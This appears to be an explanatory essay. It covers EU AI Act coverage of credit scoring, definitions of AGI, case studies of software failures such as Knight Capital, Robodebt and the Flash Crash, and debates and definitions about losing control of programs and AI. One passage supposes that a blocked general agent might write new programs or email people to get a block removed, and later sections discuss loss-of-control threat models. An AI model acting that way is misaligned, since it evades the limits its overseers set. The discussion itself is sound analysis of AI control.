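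The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) thinks the exclusion is much narrower than banks suppose. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that the paragraph covers regression only where it helps speed up other calculations. The Commission's own examples fit this reading, since they concern weather simulations and satellite bandwidth, and none involves a decision about a person. The Commission also distinguishes improving computing performance from adjusting a "decision making" model, and ICCL puts a regression that decides who gets a public benefit in the second group. ICCL called the argument from long use "bizarre", which seems right, because a method's age doesn't affect whether it infers anything.

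Banks and insurers read the same paragraph as a promise. The German Banking Industry Committee's lobbying paper *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (April 2026) reported signs that the EU's AI Office might go back on it. The Committee argues that a stand-alone scorecard is not AI because its structure is fixed, anyone can trace the effect of each variable, and the same inputs always give the same score. It accepts that the same regression could belong to an AI system if software regularly retrained it or generated new variables for it, changing how it reached decisions.

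That matches the difference between a fixed scorecard and a lender's automatic retraining, which matters for agency. It is weaker as a reading of the Act, because the Committee's test relies heavily on whether a system adapts, while the Act says only that an AI system "may" adapt after deployment. A neural network that never changes after training is still an AI system under the Commission's guidelines.

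Whether the Act covers the scorecard is unsettled. DAV (2026), the German actuaries' association, wrote in June 2026 that the final guidelines still left considerable room for interpretation on linear and logistic regression. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer. The Act's wording probably includes the scorecard, because a procedure derived its weights from data, but the most natural reading of the guidelines' sentence naming logistic regression excludes it.

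### Credit scoring as a high-risk use

This uncertainty matters because the Act lists credit scoring among its "high-risk" uses, which carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. The entry covers AI systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit scores. But the *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024), from the European Banking Federation and other financial lobby groups, says that lenders' credit scores come mostly from traditional techniques such as logistic regression and decision trees. If all of those techniques fall outside the Act's definition of AI, the entry excludes most of the systems it appears to describe.

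The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for comment in May 2026, leave open which programs count as AI. A system must meet the definition of AI before it can be classified as high-risk, and "not every software application or automated decision-making system" does. The guidelines' credit-scoring examples give the system's purpose and the data it uses, but not its method.

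Under the European Commission's draft, a credit agency's scoring system is high-risk even if a different company uses the score to decide, which rules out the defence that SCHUFA tried under data protection law. A bank's scoring system is still high-risk if an employee approves each refusal, because the classification depends on what the system is for. Fraud detection and separate systems that only set prices don't count as credit scoring. For roads, the draft covers only safety components, such as AI that adjusts traffic lights, and only if a member state has identified the operator as critical. A number plate reader used only for billing would seem to fall outside this category, though the Commission doesn't discuss tolls.

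The duties for credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, to 2 August 2028. Systems in use before the cut-off date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, so a lender with an old scorecard may have a reason not to redesign it. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt final guidelines on high-risk systems by the end of 2026. In November, IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) reported that ISACA, an association of IT auditors, was urging lenders to test their scoring for bias now, because retraining a model takes months.

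A program can cause harm whichever side of the legal line the courts put it on. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared several kinds of model on 20,000 loan applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. None of the models used ethnicity or other sensitive attributes as an input.

| Model | How often it ranks a good borrower above a defaulter | Favourable outcomes for a marginalised group, relative to others |
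|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 73% | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 79% | 0.58 |

The neural network was more accurate than the plain regression but treated the group worse. Even the regression gave the group's members favourable outcomes at only two-thirds of the rate for other applicants. Giving some past cases more weight in training raised that ratio to 0.85 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. One lender's data can't show how common such gaps are, but a regulator that exempted regression would have exempted this model despite its gap.

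### What would count as general AI?

Defining general AI requires specifying how many tasks a system must do, and how well. *Levels of AGI* (2023), a widely used framework by Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, graded performance from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult) to "superhuman" (better than everyone), and separately classified systems as narrow or general. It rated Stockfish as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as general but only emerging.

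They graded autonomy separately from ability, as Feng and colleagues later did. On this account, an AGI could be limited to answering questions, and calling a system "general" would not specify what it may do without asking permission.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes a more exact test. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures this in ten equally weighted areas taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence. These include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, vision, speed and several kinds of memory. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27%, and its successor GPT-5 scored just under 60%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories because, unlike a new employee, neither could retain what it learned from one conversation to the next.

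Autonomy is not one of the ten areas, so a system could score 100% even if a person had to approve every sentence it wrote. The bot that bills drivers all night would score almost nothing, although it runs on its own.

The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-5. They have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and as agents they can often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a full day. They are clearly not narrow. If general AI means a system that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do, including new ones, they are at least close to it. Hendrycks and colleagues' test is stricter about weak spots. A model that still couldn't store lasting memories would lose the full 10% for that area, however good it was at mathematics.

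### Does generality matter for control?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, questioned whether anyone would need general agents at all. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, he imagined many separate AI services, each far better than people at one kind of job, such as translation, engineering design or political strategy. Running, lifting and fighting had to evolve in one body, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines. Similarly, a superhuman translation program would only translate, and wouldn't even try to get better at it.

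Drexler's account of AI services extends the ordinary-programs view of bots to programs far cleverer than any Suarez discussed. Drexler expected such services to fail through normal bugs that testing had missed, but he worried more about misuse by criminals, hostile armies and companies. His worry about misuse resembles Suarez's fear of despotism, and keeping each service narrow does not remove it.

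The review also cites a related concern from the AI researcher Paul Christiano that AI services may be much better at goals that are easy to measure, such as clicks or profits, than at vague ones, such as giving users something of real value. Credit scoring already has this problem in a small way. A lender can train a model to predict repayment because it can measure who repays, but it has no comparable record of whether the loan helped the borrower.

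Critics doubted that services would stay separate, because some work, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack (the review's example), needs broad knowledge when there are few past examples to learn from. Drexler accepted this, but argued that a system with broad knowledge could still be a service that answers requests and has no goals of its own. The reviewer also expected pressure to build agents, because a system that carries out its own plans gets more done than one that gives them to a person to check. The critics have mostly been right. Companies built general models that translate, write code and give advice, and then ran those same models as agents.

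Drexler's more important claim was about agency, and the success of general models doesn't refute it. A reader who commented on the review thought the danger lay in systems that keep learning from data influenced by their own output, and expected financial trading programs to become agents first. David Krueger, who was studying the question for a doctorate, replied that feedback from the world doesn't by itself make a system try to influence the world, and that designers could build systems that optimize only for the immediate result. For example, the predictions of the retrained credit model described earlier change who repays, but the model doesn't select them for that effect.

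Some definitions of loss of control cover only general-purpose AI. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) quote one that applies only to "an autonomous, general-purpose AI" that people fail to constrain. Under that definition, a credit-scoring system could never be out of control, even if it prevented half a country from borrowing and nobody could replace it. Chin and colleagues reject this restriction and argue that people can lose control through AI far below superintelligence (AI much more capable than any person), simply because it disrupts something they rely on. They add that this has been possible for a long time.

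Their view of bots is the better one, but generality still makes a practical difference. A program that does one task can go wrong in a limited number of ways. Minnesota's pricing program can set a bad toll, but never one above $8, and if officials disconnect it from the signs, it has no other way to reach drivers. An engineer can also check every row of a price table before it goes live. A general agent that is blocked may try another approach, perhaps by writing a new program or emailing someone who can remove the block, and an engineer can't list everything it might try.

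## When software does harm nobody intended, is that always a bug?

An engineer can check every row of a toll table and still miss a problem, because the check shows only whether the program matches its specification. If the specification itself is bad, the program has a design error, not a bug. In an interaction failure, several programs each follow a reasonable specification but cause harm through their effects on one another.

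A programmer can fix a bug in the strict sense by finding the faulty line and correcting it. Design errors and interaction failures often can't be fixed that way, so the phrase "ordinary programs with bugs" can be misleading when applied to them.

| Kind of failure | Does the program meet its specification? | Where the fault lies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | No | In the code or its installation | Knight Capital, 2012 |
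| Design error | Yes | In the rule that somebody chose | Robodebt, 2015 to 2019 |
| Interaction failure | Yes, and so do the others | In how the programs affect one another | Amazon book prices, 2011, and arguably the Flash Crash, 2010 |

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software spent about 45 minutes making share trades that nobody had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, describes what happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

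The program at fault was a router, which took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, used a counter to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer detect when it had filled an order. This did no harm for seven years because nothing switched Power Peg on.

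In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, which was due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace an older function called Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order. A "yes" would start the new function on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server with the old code. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody checked it.

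Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router buys them 100 at a time. It should stop after ten purchases, but without a working counter it keeps buying 100 shares at a time until somebody stops it. The eighth server did this with 212 small customer orders, making 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by over 10%, so other investors traded at different prices than they otherwise would have.

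Knight had warnings that morning. Starting at 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders, and the monitoring screen did not show the limit.

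The technology team then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers also contained Power Peg, so the flag now started it there too, and the problem got worse.

This was a bug in the strict sense, like the Equifax coding fault, and nobody at Knight would have defended the router's behaviour. But the SEC penalised Knight for breaking a rule that brokers must have controls to catch erroneous orders, not for the bug itself. Knight had no check comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. In October 2011, one of its trading desks had mistakenly quoted real prices from test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, and Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could send bad orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first case under the rule. The missing controls do more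 than the bug to explain why the loss was $460 million and not a few thousand.

### Robodebt

Under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government claimed back welfare payments from people who seemed to have under-reported their income. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. The software compared those figures with the income the person had reported. If they didn't match and the person couldn't produce payslips, which were sometimes years old, the software spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

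Here is how that could create a false debt, using invented figures and simpler rules than the real ones. Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above A$100 that fortnight. A woman earns A$1,600 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 and correctly receives the full benefit. Her income for the year is 13 × A$1,600 = A$20,800, which averages A$800 over 26 fortnights.

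| In each fortnight when she claimed | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$800 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | (800 − 100) × 0.5 = A$350 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$150 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$350 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$4,550. Averaging can also hide a real debt. Someone who earned A$200 in half of the fortnights and didn't report it would owe 13 × A$50 = A$650, but her average income would be A$100, which is within the allowance, so the program would find no debt. The method is accurate for people with steady earnings, but people on unemployment benefits are among the least likely to have them.

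The mistake was in the rule, not the arithmetic, so a programmer comparing the code with its specification would have found no fault. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court, approving a settlement in 2021, put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that the social services department had received legal advice in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging of this kind would be unlawful. The proposal sent to cabinet the next year did not mention the legal problem. The government stopped relying on averages alone only in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in court.

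Putting this right took longer than the scheme had lasted. A court approved a further settlement in June 2026, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Parliament then had to ensure that the compensation did not reduce anyone's benefits. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported plans to exempt payments to about 125,000 people from tax and income tests. The bill passed in September, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

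### What belongs to the specification?

Someone could still argue that Robodebt had a bug, because the law was part of its implied specification and the program departed from that specification. This is reasonable, since most specifications leave a lot unsaid. But if a specification includes everything the makers ought to have wanted, then every harmful result is a bug by definition, and the claim that programs do what people wrote them to do, apart from bugs, can never be false.

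A more useful test is how the people in charge react when they see the output. Knight's staff wanted the router stopped as soon as they understood what it was doing. The Australian program was doing what officials had asked for, and they kept it running for years despite seeing the debts and many complaints about them.

With machine-learned models, it is harder to tell whether a bug caused the harm. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had changed its classification of her several times. The Guardian's *Franken-algorithms* (2018) asked whether the cause was poor programming, too little training or hubris, and warned that "we may never know".

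The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict where she was going. Both were design errors that engineers could correct like any others.

The misclassification is different because there is no line of code to correct. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, told The Guardian that nobody knows how to write code to recognise a stop sign, so programmers have a general procedure learn from examples. The only specification for such a model is the right answer in every case. Each misclassification is a bug by that standard, but retraining the model to fix one error may introduce others.

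### A $23.7 million book about flies

The two bookshops whose programs drove up each other's prices had real counterparts. In April 2011 a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Eisen (2011) reported in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new ones cost $1,730,045.91.

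Eisen watched the prices and worked out both rules, which The Register (2011) quotes. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of a rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. If bordeebook starts the day at price p, it therefore ends at

0.9983 × 1.270589 × p ≈ 1.2684p

That is growth of about 26.8% a day, so the price doubles roughly every three days. A starting price of p becomes p × 1.2684ⁿ after n days. When profnath's price was $1.73 million, bordeebook's rule set its price at about $2.20 million.

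| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1.73 million | $2.20 million |
| 1 | $2.19 million | $2.79 million |
| 5 | $5.68 million | $7.22 million |
| 10 | $18.65 million | $23.70 million |

The final price was about 10.78 times the starting price. Each round multiplied the price by 1.2684, and ln(10.78) ÷ ln(1.2684) is 10.0, so the climb took almost exactly ten rounds. The same formula gives a rough estimate of how long nobody had been watching. If bordeebook had started at $35.54, the price of the cheapest used copy, the rise to $23.7 million would have taken about eight weeks.

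Each rule made commercial sense. A seller with a copy on the shelf can win the sale by being slightly cheaper than its rivals. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* reports Eisen's guess that bordeebook had no copy and needed a margin because it would have to buy one to fill an order. Either program could have run for years against a human rival. The prices grew only because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1, and neither program contained that product.

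A maximum price in either program would have stopped the climb, so one could call the lack of one a design error in both. But a reviewer who saw only one program would have had little reason to ask for a limit of, say, $1,000 without imagining a rival that used the other rule. This is a small, harmless example of the problem Stray raised about vetting bots one at a time.

The price peaked on 18 April, when profnath noticed it, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). Eisen recorded profnath's new price as $106.23. Bordeebook's price soon fell to $134.97, 1.27 times as much, so its program was evidently still following the same rule.

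### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in just over half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, released joint findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' account at length.

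At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund group that wanted protection against a fall in the market started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target was to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

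Under this rule, heavy trading counts as a sign that there are plenty of buyers. Usually there are, but volume can also rise because the same contracts change hands many times. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program's target for the next minute is to sell 900. If fast traders then start passing contracts back and forth and volume reaches 50,000 a minute, the target rises to 4,500, even though no new buyers have appeared. The joint report described something close to this, a 14-second stretch in which high-frequency traders (firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second) traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

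By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buyers' standing orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's own software then halted E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise. By then the trouble had spread to individual shares and funds. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 of them were made at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Most prices were back to sensible levels by 3:08.

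CME Group (2010), which runs the E-mini market, objected the next day. It said its markets had "functioned properly" and the fund's orders were legitimate. Those orders made up 1.3% of the day's trading in the contract and less than 5% of sales in the worst three and a half minutes. More than half of them went through while prices were rising. CME had an interest in defending its market and its customers, but these figures are compatible with the regulators' account. If the fund had sold 35,000 contracts by 2:45, it sold the other 40,000, which is more than half, during the recovery. A small share of sales can also matter a lot when the seller doesn't plan to buy back and most other sellers soon will.

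Kirilenko and colleagues support that last point. They examined every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. The short-term middlemen's combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed what the fund was selling. The fastest traders responded to price changes during the crash just as they had on the earlier days, while slower market makers behaved differently. On this evidence, the fast programs were not malfunctioning. However, the regulators had relied partly on an early version of the same analysis, and the researchers had all worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, so the study doesn't independently confirm the joint report.

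Other accounts give the fund's program a smaller role. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program never submitted orders that would trade immediately against existing bids, which would make it an unlikely cause of the fall. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, however, found that half of its orders were of this kind. In a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, they give what they call suggestive evidence for another mechanism. Traders normally keep prices in the futures and share markets in line by buying in one and selling in the other. If this trading broke down, the fund could sell only to the buyers in its own market.

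In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the 2010 flash crash by "spoofing", which means placing large orders and cancelling them before they trade to mislead other traders. *More on “Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?”* (Peterson, 2015) describes the allegations, including profits of $40 million. Sarao pleaded guilty the following year to spoofing and fraud. His plea does not establish what caused the crash, and he had used similar tactics on many other days without a crash following.

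The Flash Crash is therefore a less certain example of interaction failure than the book, because one could instead blame a design error in the fund's program, whose owner let it ignore the price, or manipulation by Sarao. But both explanations also depend on how other programs behaved. An order to sell 9% of recent volume is harmless if volume reflects real demand, and misleading orders do little unless other programs react to them.

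### Leveson on accidents without a faulty part

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who has studied software accidents since the 1980s, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents often happen while every component, including the software, meets its specification. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but safety depends on the whole system, including the people who operate it, so an engineer can't establish safety by testing the parts.

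One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The lander's software was supposed to shut off the engines when sensors in the legs detected the ground. The probable cause of the loss is that the sensors produced a brief signal when the legs unfolded, high above the surface, and the software treated it as touchdown. The signal was normal for that equipment, and the software responded as its programmers had been told it should. In Leveson's account, neither part failed, and the mistake was that the system's designers hadn't considered the two together.

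She concludes that engineers should start from the states a system must never enter and build in constraints to prevent them, instead of looking only for parts that might break. A ceiling on book prices would be one such constraint. Another would be a limit that actually blocked Knight's orders, which would have worked even if nobody knew that Power Peg existed.

Leveson's view that flawed requirements cause most serious software accidents is probably right for spacecraft and airliners, but it may not hold for software in general. Her evidence comes largely from accident investigations in industries that test their code heavily, which removes many coding errors before launch. A firm like Knight, which had no written procedure for installing code on its router, can still lose a fortune to an ordinary bug.

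One could also object that if the specification for the whole lander was "land safely", the lander failed to meet it, so the accident looks like a bug at a higher level. Leveson could accept this description, but the programmers would still have no error to find in their own code, where people usually look for a bug.

### Nissenbaum on blame

Calling a failure a bug can also affect whether anyone answers for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued this in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), which lists bugs as one of four barriers to accountability. She counted errors in modelling and design as bugs, as well as errors in code. Software experts are right that any large program will contain bugs, but people can wrongly conclude from this that nobody is at fault for a particular failure.

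She answers that some errors really are unavoidable, while others come from carelessness, and that a profession needs standards of care to tell them apart. Knight's case shows how such standards could work. A firm with a large trading system was almost certain to make some installation error over the years. But someone could have checked the eighth server, and the SEC thought a simple double-check could have averted the whole event.

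A second barrier on her list, "many hands", is that so many people contribute to a system that no individual seems responsible for the result. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil later described a similar problem to the Guardian, saying that when programs adapt and interact, it becomes extremely difficult to assign responsibility to particular pieces of code. That is plausible for stock markets, but it would be a poor excuse for Robodebt, where an inquiry could trace the decisions through memos and legal advice.

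Nissenbaum's argument is a problem for the view that bots are ordinary programs with bugs, but it also applies to the opposite view. Saying "the bots have taken over" obscures the people involved at least as much as saying "it was a bug". The name Robodebt also obscures them, because it suggests that a robot raised the debts, when officials chose the rule and kept defending it.

### Human choices and human repairs

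Defenders of the ordinary-programs view can accept all three categories and still reply that human choices led to every failure. A technician missed a server, and managers had not required a check. Officials chose to average incomes. Two booksellers picked their multipliers, and a fund manager told a program to sell without regard to price. None of the programs had goals that conflicted with its owner's, and people eventually stopped each failure.

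The Guardian adds that once a program has gone wrong, its owners can update every copy to prevent a repeat, whereas people keep repeating one another's mistakes. This is a real advantage, but it depends on somebody diagnosing the fault correctly. Knight's team, under pressure, instead spread the fault to seven more servers.

The cases also differed in who could fix them. Knight owned its router and could stop it. Either bookseller could have ended the price spiral alone. The Australian government could have ended Robodebt at any time, but that didn't help the people with false debts until lawyers and a court intervened. No single firm owned all the programs behind the Flash Crash, and exchanges and regulators controlled the rules that connected them.

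In that last case, people could make repairs without agreeing on the cause. The SEC approved trading pauses for individual shares within weeks. CME recommended wider use of pauses like its own and an end to "stub quotes", placeholder orders at prices as low as a penny that had turned into real trades during the crash. An expert panel, the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee, published its *Recommendations Regarding Regulatory Responses to the Market Events of May 6, 2010* in February 2011. A pause is useful whether a clumsy fund, a spoofer or a broken link between markets starts the fall. This is Leveson's kind of remedy, since it constrains the whole market without changing the individual trading programs.

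A program also stopped the fall in the E-mini. Nobody could have studied the market and decided to halt it in time, so people contributed by installing the five-second pause beforehand. The later rules did not end such episodes altogether. Eric Hunsader, the founder of Nanex, showed The Guardian's reporter that "mini flash crashes" were happening every week by 2014, though he couldn't prove exactly why.

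Tracing a failure to human choices shows that the programs had no agenda against their owners, but not that anyone could have foreseen the result or stopped it before the damage was done. Chin and colleagues observe that people can lose control at one level while keeping it at another. On that view, Knight's staff could have lost control of a router for 45 minutes while regulators still controlled the market.

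## What does it take to lose control of a program?

In May 1960, the journal *Science* published an essay by Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Wiener argued that people could lose control of a machine that they had built themselves and could, given time, understand. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, replied in the same journal that September that this fear rested on a mistake about where a machine's purposes come from.

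### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. He granted that people could perhaps understand any machine they made "sooner or later", but they might do so only after it had finished its task. Similarly, a driver who sees a wall ahead needs time to react and brake, and in a fast enough car will hit the wall first, even if the driver understands how the car works.

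His argument amounts to an inequality. People can stop a machine only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is done.

An off switch shortens only the time it takes to act. Wiener also worried about the time it takes to notice a problem. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients have working muscles but can't stand up because their bodies send no information about the position of their limbs. In another of his examples, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum output, and unsaleable bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Six months is slow by software standards, but the owner still finds out too late.

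Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes extracts from Samuel's reply, in which he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that, apart from rare malfunctions, nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page with the headline "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World".

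Samuel had a personal stake in the argument because he had written IBM's checkers program, and Wiener used programs of this kind as his main example. They adjusted the weights of factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction they could beat their programmers. Wiener concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

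That conclusion seems wrong, because a person can lose the ability to predict a program without losing control of it. Samuel could not predict every move his program made, but he could stop it whenever he liked, and he wanted a program that played better than he did.

Samuel was right that a machine's purposes come from its programmers. Even Knight Capital's runaway router was running code that the firm's own programmers had put there years before. But this doesn't answer Wiener's main argument, because a machine can follow its programmer's instructions exactly and still finish before the programmer can withdraw them. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so how long it took to find the cause mattered far more than who had written the code.

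Delay does not explain every failure, though. Australian officials had years to stop the Robodebt scheme but kept it going. A second warning in Wiener's essay is closer to this case. He wrote that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is "the purpose which we really desire". Even this warning assumes that the makers will regret the result when they see it.

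Two decades later Samuel had not changed his mind. In comments drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called his fears "largely unjustified". He preferred a paper from the early 1950s in which Wiener had written that machines were dangerous only as an embodiment of "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Despite Samuel's tone, both men traced the danger to human mistakes. They disagreed about whether people would have time to correct them.

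Nearly half a century apart, Wiener and Suarez both used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and can't make it stop. Wiener pointed out that the boy might drown before he found the right spell, even if it were somewhere in his master's library. In the published summary of his talk, Suarez added that in real life no master sorcerer will come back to break the spell.

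### The worm that its author couldn't recall

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another across the internet. It got in by guessing weak passwords and exploiting flaws in common network software, but it did not delete any files. According to the US appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, Morris wanted to demonstrate how poor computer security was, and he meant the worm to spread without attracting attention.

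Several copies on one computer would slow it down and expose the worm. Each copy therefore checked whether a new computer already had the worm, and normally moved on if the result was positive. Morris realised that programmers could protect their computers by faking a positive result, so he made the worm copy itself anyway on every seventh positive result. He expected shutdowns to limit the number of copies, since they stopped the worm and typically happened every week or two.

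Under this rule, the worm could keep multiplying even after it had spread to nearly every computer it was able to reach. At that point, nearly every check finds a copy already there, but about one check in seven installs another anyway. A copy that makes A checks before a restart removes it therefore leaves behind about A ÷ 7 new copies, so the worm multiplies if A is above 7 and dwindles if A is below 7. A copy that lasts a week has to check only slightly more than once a day for the worm to multiply.

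The real copies checked far more often than that. As an invented example, suppose each copy checked seven times an hour. Each would add one copy an hour, so the total would double every hour. A computer with one copy at six in the evening would have about 64 by midnight. Infected computers slowed down until people could hardly use them.

Morris soon saw that the worm was spreading much faster than he had expected and contacted a friend at Harvard. They sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it. But the worm had clogged the network, and the court found that the message did not get through until it was too late.

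The usual figure for the worm's spread, 6,000 computers or a tenth of the internet, is a rough estimate. Paul Graham, a friend of Morris's, later recalled that somebody had guessed there were about 60,000 computers on the internet and that the worm might have infected 10% of them. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed the worm, circulated fixes, and had largely got rid of it within days.

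The worm supports both sides of the 1960 argument. As Samuel would have expected, it had no will, and Morris wrote every rule in it. The one-in-seven rule was a design error, not a bug, because Morris had misjudged how often the copies would check for one another. But the worm also supports Wiener's point, because Morris understood the program better than anyone and still could not stop it.

The Morris worm is also a counterexample to the claim that every bot has an owner who can switch it off. It ran on thousands of computers that belonged to other people, and Morris had not built in a command to stop it. The worm was therefore beyond his control, but the computers' owners could still switch off or repair their own machines.

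### Three definitions

Many definitions of "loss of control" in writing about AI would exclude the Morris worm, which was neither general-purpose nor AI. The definition mentioned earlier, from Somani and colleagues (2025), covers only general-purpose AI that people fail to constrain, and it requires consequences that are unintended and could be catastrophic. Chin and colleagues group it with the International AI Safety Report 2026, which describes AI systems operating outside human control. That report is an expert assessment led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

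A narrow definition like this is useful to a government preparing for an AI system that evades its operators, because a term that also covered every runaway program would not help it plan. But the definition is a poor guide to what control is. It excludes a program that its own author tried and failed to stop, yet includes a similar failure in a more capable program.

Stix and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, grade events by how severe they are and how long they persist.

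- A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is too minor or too brief to count in a national risk assessment.
- *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, but only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction.

The grades are helpful because people use "loss of control" both for a chatbot that ignores an instruction and for the end of humanity. But they measure harm better than control. A program could run for years on a forgotten server, beyond anyone's reach, without harming anybody, and a despot's software could do terrible and lasting damage while obeying every command. Anyone using the scale must therefore decide that an event involved a loss of control before grading how large it was.

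Chin and colleagues think that most of this literature lacks a definition of control. They define it as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not already certain to happen, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway. Someone who wins a fair lottery did not control the outcome, because buying a ticket is not a reliable way to win.

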